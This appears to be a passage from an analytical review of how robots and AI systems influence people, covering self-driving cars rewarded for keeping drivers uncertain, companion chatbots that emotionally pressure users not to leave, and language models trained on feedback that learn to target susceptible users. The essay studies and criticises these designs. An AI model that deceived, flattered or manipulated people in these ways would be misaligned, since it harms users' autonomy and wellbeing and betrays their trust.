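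In the merging game, a commuter who keeps going gains 2 points if the car backs off and loses 6 if it doesn't. For a single morning, testing the car is worthwhile only if they are more than 75% sure that it is bluffing. But suppose that their δ is 0.95 and that a car which backs off once will always do so. They would then gain 40 points on average from calling a bluff, so they should test the car even if they think there is only a 14% chance that it is bluffing. Few people would risk a scrape on those odds. The more dangerous it is to refuse to yield, the less people learn about whether they needed to, so the simulator probably makes resistance look easier than it is.

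The right information can replace some of these experiments. If the robot's maker says that it can carry two plates, even a trusting person won't be fooled when it brings only one. But knowing only that the opponent is a machine can make people easier to exploit, as it did with the students who gave in to extortion. A sign that a car is autonomous might therefore make commuters more compliant unless they can also find out what the car's planner rewards.

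An AI agent with a hidden aim can influence people even in a single conversation. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), people discussed emotional problems with an AI agent. They shifted towards a harmful choice in 42.3% of cases when the agent had a hidden aim, and in 12.8% when it was neutral. The rate was about the same, 41.5%, when the manipulative agent was also given a set of persuasion strategies. The experiment didn't test whether people would have learned to recognise the manipulation over several conversations.

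Even someone who sees what is happening needs a way to refuse or leave. In the extortion experiments, people could only cooperate or defect, so the program needed to offer them just over the 1 point they would get from mutual defection. Suppose a person could leave for a partner with whom they would average 2.5 points. By Press and Dyson's formulas, they would do better by leaving if the extortion factor exceeded about 1.56. At that limit, the extortioner's best score would fall from 3.73 to 3.33, and the person's would rise from 1.91 to 2.5.

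Refusal works less well when the other side has more power or more to gain from winning. In Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016), *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, people in the stronger position quickly began to exploit their partners and profited substantially. According to *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, extortioners also resist discipline when whoever finishes ahead gets a bonus. A robotaxi company that competes on journey times has such a bonus.

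The same robot can therefore be harmless to one person and a serious problem for another. An owner who is tired of a companion robot can sell it, if they haven't become too attached. A commuter whose second route to work takes five minutes longer will put up with a pushy car only until it delays them by more than five minutes. A patient whose clinic has only one rehabilitation robot, or a commuter with only one road, has no alternative that limits what the robot can impose on them, so a regulator or the clinic would have to set a limit.

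## Does lasting influence depend on keeping people uncertain?

People in the driving simulator stopped yielding once they could anticipate the car. Sagheb and colleagues concluded that a robot could keep its influence for longer by making itself harder to anticipate. If this is the only way, a robot can't keep its influence while being open about it, because a company that explained what its car was doing would end the car's influence. The evidence comes mainly from three small studies with people, and something other than uncertainty could explain the result of each.

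### Rewarding the robot for a driver's doubt

Sagheb and colleagues tried three ways of making a car less predictable. The first added random noise to its actions, within limits meant to prevent a crash. The second rewarded the car for taking a different path at each meeting. The third rewarded it for leaving the driver unsure of its aims, and they write that robots may "mislead humans" this way.

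For this last method, they split the car's reward into a task part, such as slowing the driver down, and a coordination part, such as avoiding a collision. The driver doesn't know the coordination part and holds a belief b about it, which gives a probability to each possibility. The car then maximises

(its ordinary reward in this meeting) + λ × H(b at the next meeting)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and λ sets how much weight the car's reward gives to the driver's uncertainty. Suppose the driver believes the car either avoids collisions or ignores them. Measured in bits, the entropy is 0 if the driver is certain which is true, 0.47 if they are 90% sure, and 1 if they think both are equally likely. With a λ of 2, the car would give up as much as 1.06 points of ordinary reward to move the driver from 90% sure to thinking both are equally likely.

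The car predicts the driver's belief by modelling the driver as trusting in Losey and Sadigh's sense, meaning that they take its behaviour at face value. After each meeting, this driver gives more probability to whichever reward best explains what the car did.

The researchers first tried the cars on five kinds of simulated driver. Two imitated people from the earlier driving study, one as they drove at the start of their sessions and the other as they drove at the end. Of the other three, one played a best response, one expected the car to repeat its recent average path, and one inferred whether the car would avoid a collision. The car with the uncertainty bonus slowed all five kinds significantly more than the plain car or the noisy one. But a person might work out that the car's behaviour was meant to confuse them, which none of these simulated drivers could do.

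### What uncertainty does in the merging game

Suppose the commuter thinks the car will merge with probability q. Yielding then earns them q points on average and keeping going earns 3 − 8q, so yielding is better if q is above 1/3. A commuter who has no idea what the car will do therefore yields, as does one who is certain it will merge. The car loses its influence only over a commuter who is fairly confident it will wait. Uncertainty is therefore most useful to a car that would back off if challenged, because it keeps the commuter from knowing that the car would do so.

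Keeping people uncertain also has a drawback. Suppose two cars each merge on half of all mornings, and a commuter knows how each one behaves.

| How the car merges | Commuter's best response | Car's average score | Commuter's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| On alternate mornings | Yield only when the car merges | 2 | 2 |
| At random | Yield every morning | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The random car gets the commuter to yield twice as often, but half the time the car is waiting too, so neither moves. Both score lower than they do with the regular car. A researcher who counted how often people yielded would still conclude that randomness works better. The reward in the driving studies has a similar bias, since it counts even pointless braking as a success.

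### A drone that sometimes held its course

Sagheb and colleagues tested the uncertainty bonus in their drone experiment with 11 people. Each person walked back and forth to fetch blocks for a tower while the drone flew across their path. The drone's reward was its forward speed, minus 10 for a collision, so it did best when the person let it go first. If the person insisted on going first, the drone had to reverse. Each person crossed paths with the drone 25 times when it used nested optimisation alone and 25 times when it also had the bonus.

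The plain drone always gave way once the person came within a fixed distance. The drone with the bonus switched at random between a shorter distance and a longer one, so people couldn't tell how close they would have to get. This drone spent significantly less time reversing than the plain one (t = 13.02, p < .001), and the researchers concluded that it had kept its influence throughout all 25 crossings.

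The evidence is weaker than this p-value suggests, because the test treats more than 300 measurements as independent when they come from only 11 people. One bold person could affect dozens of measurements. Comparing the 11 people's averages would have been sounder.

The two drones differed in boldness as well as predictability. On some crossings, the drone with the bonus held its course until the person was very close. A drone that does this may reverse less even if people walk exactly as before. The researchers could have checked this with a third drone that always waited until the person was that close. If it had reversed just as little, boldness would have been enough to explain the result.

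### A car that people found harder to predict

In 2025, Sagheb and colleagues tested their full planner with 20 people who drove using a steering wheel and pedals. Each person interacted 60 times with each of three cars, half on a highway and half at an intersection. One car used nested optimisation, another used the same method with random noise added, and the third used the full planner, which tracks both the driver's strategy and the driver's response rule. All three had the reward that favours a slower human driver, and none had a bonus for uncertainty.

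All three cars slowed people at first, but people gradually found ways around the plain car and the noisy one. The car with the full planner was still crossing the intersection ahead of them at the end. Across all meetings, people made significantly less progress with this car than with either of the others (p < .001). It had fewer collisions at the intersection, and about as many as the noisy car on the highway. These tests again use trials as the unit of analysis, with 600 per car in each setting, so they overstate how much results from 20 people can show about drivers in general.

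Afterwards, people rated the full-planner car as harder to predict than the other two, and said they had changed their driving more in response to it. The statistical tests of these ratings do use the number of people as the sample size. Sagheb and colleagues take the ratings as support for their earlier view that people find ways to avoid a robot's influence once they can predict what it will do.

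The ratings could also be explained by the planner adjusting to each driver, since a car that changes its behaviour whenever the driver does will seem hard to predict. The car might then keep its influence by adapting, with unpredictability only a by-product.

The noisy car lost its influence, so random variation is not enough to maintain it. But people found this car easier to predict than the full-planner car, and the noise may have been too slight to make them uncertain.

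In at least one model, a car can adapt to the driver and still be completely predictable. The car that merged on only three of every six mornings kept its commuter careful, and it could have done so even if the company had told the commuter in advance which mornings the car would merge.

### Trading influence against trust

Mun and colleagues accept that unpredictability preserves influence, but they worry about what it does to trust. Their planner BAIT, published in July 2026, balances two costs. Both depend on φ, which runs from 0 if the driver expects the car to push in to 1 if they expect it to give way, and on its entropy H, which is at most 1:

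influence cost = 0.8 × (1 − H)² + 0.2 × φ²

trust cost = 0.9 × H² + 0.1 × (1 − φ)²

The planner prefers lower costs. Putting in three values of φ shows what each cost favours.

| What the driver expects | Influence cost | Trust cost |
|---|---|---|
| The car will push in (φ = 0) | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| No idea (φ = 0.5) | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| The car will give way (φ = 1) | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The influence cost is far lower for a driver who has no idea whether the car will push in than for one who is certain it will. There is no reason for this difference in the merging game, since both drivers would yield.

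The 30 people in the simulator study drove beside three versions of the car, with 20 merges per version. The transparent car used only the trust cost, and the pure-influence car used only the influence cost. The third car switched to the influence cost when fewer than 60% of its last five merges had succeeded, or when it estimated that the driver expected it to give way, and otherwise used the trust cost.

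| Median rating out of 7 | Transparent | Pure influence | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust that the car would behave safely | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Comfort | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Feeling tense or uneasy | 3 | 5 | 5 |

People got further along the road beside the transparent car, and more so as the session went on. The switching car held them back significantly more than the transparent car, and about as much as the pure-influence car. People trusted the switching car significantly more than the pure-influence car, but their median trust rating of 3 was still below the middle of the scale. They also found it harder to anticipate than the transparent car, with a median rating of 4 compared with 6.

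The study cannot show that people trusted the transparent car because they understood it. The trust cost is lowest when the driver is sure that the car will give way, so this car was both the easiest to read and the most accommodating. The study did not compare it with a car that was easy to read but did not give way.

Mun and colleagues simulated a car rewarded for being predictable and for seeming assertive. Simulated drivers made 1,963 units of progress beside it, about as much as beside the transparent car (1,958) and more than beside the pure-influence car (1,534). The researchers conclude that influence depends on unpredictability, however the driver expects the car to behave.

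This would be strong evidence against open influence if people behaved like the simulated driver. But the researchers programmed that driver to become cautious when its entropy was above 0.75 and aggressive when its entropy stayed below 0.70 for six steps. An entropy of 0.70 means being about 81% sure, so the driver would challenge a car even when it was that sure the car would push in. In the merging game, challenging such a car loses about 3.5 points on average, while yielding gains 0.8.

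Mun and colleagues based this rule on earlier findings that people exploit predictable robots, but people in those studies could get past the robot or make it back off. The reward for seeming assertive was also small compared with the reward for being predictable. The car may have become predictably polite, which would explain why its result was so close to the transparent car's.

### Is it better to steer people who still trust the car?

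If a car is going to influence people anyway, it is better that they feel comfortable, because a tense drive every morning is a harm even if nobody crashes. Higher trust may also be more accurate. All three BAIT cars ruled out manoeuvres that their model rated as too risky, so people who gave the pure-influence car a 2 may have underestimated its safety.

But people who trust a machine are easier to steer. In Dezfouli and colleagues' repeated trust game, the adversary repaid people generously at first and then exploited their trust. The switching car is less extreme, but it too accommodates people only while that serves its objective. It drives politely when other drivers let it in and unpredictably when they don't, so a driver who doesn't know this may mistake its politeness for consideration.

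Whether the higher rating is a moral gain therefore depends on why people trust the car. Researchers could explain the car's objective to participants at the end and ask them to rate the car again. If participants still trusted it, the design would deserve some credit. If they stopped trusting it, they had trusted it only because they didn't know something they would object to. The higher rating would then count against the design, because their trust would have made them less likely to protect themselves.

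### Influence that grows as people learn

The bridge car that honked at bullies and then blocked them influenced people openly. Cooper and colleagues expect that over many more rounds, people would stop bullying this car altogether but keep bullying the cautious one. If so, its influence would grow as people learned about it, whereas the driving-simulator car's influence faded.

The bridge car, by contrast, carried out its threat, so people who tested it lost money in the next round. But the threat only protected the car's own turn, so the experiment doesn't show that people would accept an open rule that took away theirs.

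In *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?*, Karabag, Smith and colleagues (2023) give a mathematical reason for a robot to be predictable. In their model, a leader chooses actions with the same probabilities at every meeting, and a follower responds to how often the leader has taken each action so far. If the leader acts at random, the follower may misjudge those probabilities and respond in a way that lowers the leader's score. For several kinds of game, they prove that this loss at meeting k is at most proportional to 1/√k and is smaller for less random strategies. If the leader always takes the same action, there is no loss after the first meeting.

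In the merging game, suppose the car merges at random on 40% of mornings. A commuter who knew this would yield, because 40% is above the threshold of one third. But there is a 38% chance that the car merges three times or fewer in the first ten mornings, and a commuter who judged it by that record would not yield. If the car merged every morning instead, its behaviour would be clear after one morning.

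Karabag and colleagues also simulated a car that repeatedly met a nearly rational pedestrian. The car's best strategy with a pedestrian who knew its probabilities was to stop 53% of the time. With a pedestrian who had to infer them, this strategy still did worse than more predictable ones after 100 meetings. Less random strategies also worked better with real people in a driving simulator.

The effect of uncertainty depends on how far the two sides' goals conflict, which is why this result seems to contradict the drone study. Karabag and colleagues show that if the goals are almost directly opposed, the leader has a good strategy under which the follower's mistakes do it little harm. If the goals partly overlap, the leader benefits from being understood. In the driving studies of Sagheb and colleagues, the two goals were opposed except for avoiding collisions, so the car had little to gain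 from being understood.

### A public rule with uncertain moves

A company can announce a rule and still leave people unsure what will happen on a given day. Bus passengers may know that inspectors check one journey in ten without knowing which one. Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong (2025), in *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy*, propose something similar for cars at an intersection. They say deliberate unpredictability can be criticised as strategic dishonesty, and instead use Bayesian persuasion, a theory from economics. The car commits publicly, in advance, to how often it will nudge forward slightly as a signal in each situation.

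In their model, the car intends either to go or to stop, and the human driver can drive through or wait until the road is clear. Driving through earns the driver 1 point if the car stops and loses them r points if it goes. Waiting earns them 0 points if the car goes and loses them 1 point if it stops. If r is 2, the driver is willing to wait when they think the chance that the car will go is at least 0.5.

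How far a signal changes the driver's belief depends on their trust t, between 0 and 1:

belief = (1 − t) × prior belief + t × belief if they fully trusted the signal

Suppose the driver starts out thinking that there is a 0.3 chance that the car will go, and the car nudges forward only when it is about to go. A driver who fully trusted this signal would then be certain, with a belief of 1. For anyone else to wait, their belief has to reach the threshold:

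(1 − t) × 0.3 + t × 1 ≥ 0.5

This gives 0.7t ≥ 0.2, so t must be at least 2/7, or about 0.29. If a driver's trust is lower, no signal can persuade them, because even a fully revealing signal leaves their belief below 0.5.

If the driver's trust is higher, the car can also sometimes nudge forward when it is going to stop, and the driver will still wait. Peng and colleagues calculate how often it can do this. Their formula gives these results for 100 meetings in which the car goes 30 times.

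| Driver's trust | Nudges when the car goes | Nudges when the car stops | Times the driver waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/7 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 17 | 47 |
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 60 |

With a fully trusting driver, half of the nudges are false alarms. The driver knows this, and their belief of 0.5 after a nudge is correct. So this car can influence people without hiding its aims or its rule, as long as it keeps them unsure what it will do this time.

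But openness doesn't make the scheme good for the driver. A fully trusting driver would average 0.7 points per meeting with an honest signal. With the persuasive one, they wait needlessly 30 times and drive through safely 40 times, which averages 0.1. They would average the same if the car sent no signal and they always drove through, so they gain nothing from the signal, while the car gets people to wait as often as possible, as its designers wanted. The table also shows that the drivers who trust the car most get the most false alarms, which is another reason not to treat trust as a benefit in itself.

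Peng and colleagues tested the scheme in a simulation with eight autonomous cars and eight human-driven ones on a figure-of-eight track. There were no collisions, and the simulated drivers waited at 38% of crossings. With honest signals, they would have waited at 20%. When the autonomous cars wrongly assumed that drivers fully trusted them, their nudges were too small to persuade the drivers to wait. The cars drove on anyway, and about 20% of crossings ended in a collision.

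The drivers were simulated, and their trust never changed. A real commuter who repeatedly waited for nothing might trust the nudge less, and the car would then have to give fewer false alarms for the nudge to keep working. If the commuter's trust fell to 2/7, only an honest signal would still work. Repeated meetings could therefore lead such a car to signal more honestly, as long as people notice the false alarms.

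### When the robot and the person share a goal

A robot may also have a reason to withhold information from someone who wants the same thing. *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* (Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey, 2023) studies teams in which both partners get the same reward, but the person doesn't know how capable the robot is. The robot can reveal its ability by its actions, such as reaching for a distant block, but this takes time and may not suit what its partner is doing. In the paper's simulations, hiding its ability was more often the best policy when interactions were short or people learned slowly. As interactions got longer, revealing it was best more often.

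In a test of this, 13 people built towers with a robot arm. The team gained half a point when both partners chose the same block and lost half a point when they chose different ones. Taller blocks earned a small bonus, but only a capable robot could lift them. An opaque robot chose the same blocks whether or not it was capable, while a transparent robot chose blocks that showed whether it was. People correctly judged whether the robot was capable 75% of the time when it was transparent and 48% of the time, about chance, when it was opaque. Teams with the opaque robot still scored significantly higher.

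In an online study, 30 people shared control of a simulated car with a robot for three moves at a time. They, too, scored higher with the opaque version. People did not clearly prefer one robot to the other in either study.

The opaque arm probably helped because it was consistent. People didn't know what it could do, but they could guess which block it would choose next. The drone with the uncertainty bonus, by contrast, hid its next move as well as its aims. The tower study therefore doesn't support erratic behaviour, even in short tasks. It also provides little evidence about long relationships, since each tower had only six blocks and Sagheb and colleagues found no significant learning from one tower to the next. Their case for transparency over longer periods relies on simulation.

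### An experiment that could settle the question

To find out whether lasting influence needs uncertainty, researchers would have to compare cars that push in equally often but differ in what people know about them. People could drive for a few minutes every weekday for several months, each with one of three cars:

- a car that earns a bonus for the driver's uncertainty and whose aims stay hidden;
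- the same car, with a plain explanation of its reward, including the bonus;
- a car with an announced conditional rule, such as taking alternate turns and refusing to yield the next day to anyone who took its turn, with a signal whenever it applies the rule.

In the studies so far, people met each robot 20 to 60 times. That may be too few meetings to learn how a random robot behaves, and a driver who has watched one for three months may know its habits well enough to stop being cautious. Researchers should compare people rather than trials. They should also record both sides' scores, because a car that made everyone hesitate would look successful if they measured only how often drivers yield.

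If only the car with hidden aims still influenced people in the third month, designers would have to choose between influencing people effectively and being open about it. If the car whose aims were explained did just as well, companies could no longer say that they need to keep a car's aims secret for it to influence people.

A further test would have the car announce a rule that gives it more than its share of turns. People might well follow a fair rule but resist an unfair one. If so, announcing the rule would limit what the car could get people to do, but mostly by ruling out demands they had good reason to refuse.

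## How influence is misused or becomes unsafe

A robot whose influence lasts for months can also do harm for months. Its owner may want something from people that they don't want to give. Its training may reward the wrong behaviour without anyone noticing, or its model of a person may be out of date. Some of the harm may fall on people the robot has never met. The evidence for these harms includes records of chatbots pressing real users to stay, but much of the worry about cars and home robots rests on simulations, short experiments or argument alone.

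### Products that make it hard to leave

AI companions are chatbots that people use as friends or romantic partners. Their makers earn money mostly from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so they gain when people stay longer. A company that keeps whatever features prolong use may end up with a product that makes leaving uncomfortable, even if no one intended that.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six apps respond when someone says goodbye. They sent each app 200 farewells, each after only four exchanges of small talk. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies put emotional pressure on the user, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. None of the replies from the sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish from a public benefit corporation, did this. A language model wrote the users'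 side of each chat, so the figures don't measure how often real users receive such replies.

To test whether the pressure works, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person got one of six replies and could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a goodbye followed by one of these replies (the neutral one was slightly different) and rated how likely they would be to quit the app.

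| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed (seconds) | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 46 |
| Hints that there is one more thing to say | 98 | 43 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 74 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 55 | 60 |
| Protests that the user is leaving so soon | 43 | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 | 70 |

People who got the hint stayed because they were curious, and many others kept writing out of politeness or annoyance. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a sample of 250 chats that continued after the pressure, about three quarters of the users said again that they wanted to leave.

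The hint kept people longest and made them no more likely to quit. A company that removed whatever its customers complained about would therefore drop the pleas and the grabbing but keep the hint.

Each person had only one session, and the hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15. Its effect doesn't seem to depend on a relationship, so the experiment is poor evidence about influence that builds up over time.

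In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) studied longer relationships by interviewing 16 people who had been romantically involved with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. The companions sent messages claiming they needed the user's care, pushed the relationship forward and started sexual exchanges that users didn't want. When one user suggested breaking up, the companion replied with a threat of suicide.

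These are commercial products in ordinary use, so people have already faced this kind of pressure outside the laboratory. The study can't show how common it is, because the researchers recruited some participants from people who had posted publicly about their AI relationships.

Companion apps also pressure users outside the conversation. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) went through five popular apps screen by screen, and also bought and cancelled subscriptions. All five apps used design tricks to increase spending or use. HiWaifu shows a pop-up suggesting similar characters whenever the user closes a chat, and Linky has daily tasks and slot-machine games.

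It is less clear whether companions leave people worse off. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the app Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. But nearly two thirds of the first group had dropped out, and the researchers could only partly correct for this. People who are already losing touch with friends may also be more likely to keep a companion.

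*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting daily with an AI companion or playing word games. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming. This is evidence against calling companions addictive in general, but we can infer little from it about someone who chose a companion for themselves and kept it for a year.

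Findings about chatbots also do not automatically apply to robots. Andriella and colleagues report that patients followed instructions from a physical robot more than from a tablet, but that several comparisons of trust found no difference between a robot and a virtual character or smart speaker. A body does give a robot new ways to apply pressure. In the goodbye experiment, the chatbot could only describe grabbing the user's arm, but a home robot could physically block the doorway.

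### Children and dependent older people

The American consumer group PIRG tested four toys with built-in chatbots and found that two of them at times discouraged the testers from leaving (quoted in FlowingData, 2025). The toys, which include the robot Miko 3, are for children aged 3 to 12, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. The testers were adults, so the finding does not show how children respond.

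An experiment suggests that children may respond strongly to a robot's displays of emotion. In *Emotionally Expressive Robots* (Zibetti, Palmer and colleagues, 2025), 22 children in Paris each made a necklace with a small humanoid robot. The child offered a bead, the robot looked happy or sad, and the child decided whether to keep the bead. When the robot looked sad, children swapped the bead in 124 of 132 cases. The experiment had no trials with a neutral robot, and the children knew that they and the robot were making the necklace together, so they may simply have been considerate. Still, a toy that looked sad whenever a child wanted to stop playing would rely on the same readiness to please it.

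*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) sorted Reddit discussions of teenagers' use of companion chatbots into 53 topics. These included emotional support, but also attachment, harm and dependence on the company that runs the chatbot. People who post about a problem are not a typical sample, and the study doesn't estimate how many teenagers have such problems.

Dependent older people may have fewer ways to escape a robot's influence than either group. One care home resident refused to sleep without the robotic seal Paro. This is a single case, but it shows how someone can come to depend on a comforting device to sleep. Someone with dementia may also forget yesterday's pressure and so never notice a pattern that another user would learn to resist, although this is an argument rather than a finding.

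### Learning to please the people who are easiest to please

A company can cause similar harm while trying to make its customers happy. If engineers train a system to get higher user ratings for its answers, it will learn to do whatever raises those ratings. De Freitas and colleagues describe one familiar result, sycophancy, in which a chatbot flatters people or echoes their beliefs.

Suppose a companion robot asks its owner for a rating every evening. Honest advice earns 1 point from everyone. Praising people's worst ideas earns 3 points from the most susceptible 2% and −2 from everyone else. A robot that praised everyone's worst ideas would average −1.9 points, so training would discourage this. A robot that could recognise the susceptible owners, and praised only their worst ideas, would average 1.04 points, slightly more than an honest robot, so training would favour it.

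In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were open to manipulation, the models learned to target them and behaved well with the rest. Extra safety training helped in some cases, but in others it made the manipulation subtler.

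A milder version soon appeared in a real product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company later said that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably contributed. The evidence that systems single out vulnerable people comes from simulated users, not from this case.

Even a rare weakness affects many people when a system has hundreds of millions of users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. Rauh and colleagues give a figure of 800 million weekly users, so that would be about 1.2 million people.

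People can also come to depend on a system not designed for companionship. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) describes a study in which people at first preferred other humans for emotional support. After a month of routine conversation with a general-purpose chatbot, their preferences had shifted noticeably towards AI.

Franklin and Ashton warn that a robot that learns its owner's preferences could make its job easier by making the owner more predictable. For physical robots, this risk is still theoretical.

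### Counting on someone who has changed

A planner that relies on people yielding becomes dangerous when they no longer yield. In the merging game, the car does better by merging than by waiting if the commuter is more than two-thirds likely to yield. Suppose the commuter has yielded on 190 of the last 200 mornings, and the car uses that average, 95%, as its prediction. Merging then has an expected value of 2.6 points.

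Then the commuter begins to refuse, perhaps because a neighbour has told them that the car backs off, or because their daughter now drives the same vehicle to work. If the car weights every morning equally, its estimate falls below two thirds only after 86 refusals. Each refusal is a blocked merge, with hard braking or a scrape. A car that used only the last 20 mornings would need six or seven refusals, but it would also be quicker to mistake a run of distracted mornings for a change of mind.

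Researchers have shown these two steps separately. Real people in the driving simulator stopped yielding to a car that didn't adapt, but the evidence that a mistaken model causes more collisions comes from simulated drivers.

The robot partly causes this risk. After a long run of successful merges, the car is most confident that the commuter will yield, but by then the commuter may be tired of yielding.

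### Effects outside the relationship

Sagheb and colleagues' worry that assertive cars will make people more aggressive drivers is plausible, but their studies did not follow people after they left the simulator. There is some evidence of carry-over from much simpler robots. *Scammed By Robots*, by Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel, describes an earlier experiment in which two robots tossed a ball mostly to each other and left the human player out. Afterwards, these players were more compliant with another person. The researchers attribute this to people trying harder to belong when they feel excluded. So a robot can change how someone treats other people, at least for a short time, even when it gains nothing from the change.

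Another side effect is relying on a robot too much. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide people to a room and then staged a fire emergency. All 26 participants followed the robot to get out, although half had just seen it navigate badly.

Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) later found that people in a virtual maze trusted a robot much less after it had guided them poorly. The earlier result may differ because that experiment had smoke and an alarm, or because its robot was physically present. The two results suggest that people may forgive a robot's mistakes when they have little time to think, but they don't support a general rule that people follow robots blindly.

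This could get worse the longer someone uses a robot. Andriella and colleagues cite a longer-term study in which people tended to trust a robot more in later sessions. They also report that after a system failure, people were more willing to keep using a robot than a smart speaker. If a robot has been right for a year, its owner may reasonably stop checking its advice, and would then be unprepared when it is wrong.

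### Steering people into revealing what they want

A robot can also influence people to get information from them. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, designed a planner that steers people into situations where their next move shows what they are trying to do. It rates a situation s by adding up the disagreement between every pair of possible goals:

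M(s) = the sum, over all pairs of goals i and j, of D(πᵢ, πⱼ)

Here πᵢ is the set of probabilities for what a person with goal i would do next in situation s, and D measures how much two such sets differ. If M is above a chosen threshold, the situation is a critical decision point.

Suppose a car's model gives equal odds that a commuter is relaxed or in a hurry. On an open road both kinds of commuter keep going, so D is 0 and the car learns nothing. If the car edges over the line, a hurried commuter accelerates 80% of the time and a relaxed one 20% of the time, which gives a D of 0.6 by one common measure. If the commuter brakes, the probability that they are relaxed rises to 80%.

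The same technique can help the person or work against them. In a simulated kitchen, a robot and a person took turns preparing one of 30 recipes, and only the person knew which. The robot fetched items that many recipes need, such as a spoon, so that the person would soon have to add an ingredient that revealed the recipe. A recipe took 18.7 steps on average, and the planner added 0.7 steps, compared with 7 to 11 for the alternatives, so the person benefited from being understood.

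In a game of hide-and-seek, a robot seeker got the hider to reveal its route and used that information to catch it. The seeker first let itself be seen, which made the hider evade it. The seeker then moved out of sight near a point where the possible escape routes split. When the hider resumed its original route, the seeker could see which one it was. In tests with real robots, the seeker needed 27 time steps on average, while the two other methods took 24 and 39 steps longer.

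Ghose and colleagues operated the hider themselves in the real trials and played the human cook in two kitchen demonstrations, so no outside participants have yet interacted with the planner. They also assume that people act rationally, make no mistakes and keep the same goal throughout. The experiments show that the technique can work, but the harm is inferred from what someone could do with it.

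That inference is plausible. A car could edge towards many drivers to find the relaxed ones, then push in only in front of them. A shop robot could move a product out of reach to see how far a customer will follow it, and the shop could then raise the price. People can decline to answer a question, but they can't use a junction without showing how they drive. Over many meetings, the robot could also combine small clues that reveal little on their own.

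### One policy in thousands of robots

Human drivers differ, so others can ignore a pushy one as an exception. When a company installs the same policy in thousands of cars, that way of driving becomes a regular part of traffic. Waymo has already made its cars more assertive, which shows that a company can change how a fleet drives. Such a change may also shift the habits of a whole city, but this has been argued rather than shown.

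With a fleet, limits that would work for a single car also fail. Suppose the commuter who starts shutting cars out after four merges in six mornings meets two of the company's cars every day. If the company allows each car three merges in that period, the commuter could face six while both cars obey the rule. The company would have to count merges across the fleet. Its cars would then need to recognise individual commuters and share records about them, which creates a privacy problem.

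A group of robots can put pressure on a person. In *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?*, Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues (2025) asked 17 people which of two words better described a set of images. Each person then heard two robots' answers and could change their own. They changed it in 23% of trials when both robots disagreed with them, but in only 1% to 3% when one robot disagreed and the other agreed. The researchers had chosen words that fitted the images about equally well, so people lost little by changing their answer.

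Two robots that agree may provide less evidence than they seem to. Suppose each is right 80% of the time when choosing between two equally likely answers. If they judge independently and agree, the chance that they are right is 94%. If they run the same software and always give the same answer, the chance is still 80%. A customer who asks a second robot in the same shop may mistake a repeat of the first answer for a second opinion.

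Heimann Saadon and colleagues tested what happens when people think robots have ganged up on them. Forty-eight people bet chocolate coins on the position of a card. They played against one lamp-shaped robot, the dealer, while another, the adviser, recommended a card. For half the participants, the adviser was right nine times and then wrong in a final double-or-nothing round. Those participants lost everything, and the two robots turned to each other and made a celebratory movement.

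Of the 24 people in this group, 16 described the bad tip as a deliberate deception, and only two called it a mistake. The group also rated robots in general more negatively than did the people whose adviser was always right. A researcher had controlled both robots, so the robots had not planned the betrayal that people were reacting to.

The experiment doesn't show which part of the betrayal mattered. The first group lost their coins and saw the robots celebrate, while the comparison group won every coin they could, which may have made them fonder of robots. A third group that lost through an obvious malfunction would have helped separate these effects. The researchers also measured attitudes straight after the game and note that the effect may be temporary. If it lasts, one company's dishonest robots could make people distrust honest robots from other companies.

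### Safeguards in practice

Limits on collision risk are the most developed safeguard, and robots near people need them, but they don't restrict manipulation. In Mun and colleagues' study, even the cars that left drivers tense had such a limit. These limits also don't constrain companion chatbots, which can't collide with anyone.

A limit on collision risk can give a car an incentive to make people timid. Suppose a rule forbids any merge with more than a 2% chance of a collision, and a collision happens whenever the commuter fails to brake. The rule forbids merging in front of an ordinary commuter who brakes 95% of the time, but allows it in front of a timid one who brakes 99% of the time. A car that planned far enough ahead could gain by creeping over the lane line every morning until the commuter became timid enough for the rule to allow a merge. The risk calculation also depends on the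 car's model of the commuter, so it fails when that model is out of date. Engineers could reduce both problems by calculating the risk for a driver who brakes less reliably than the commuter usually does.

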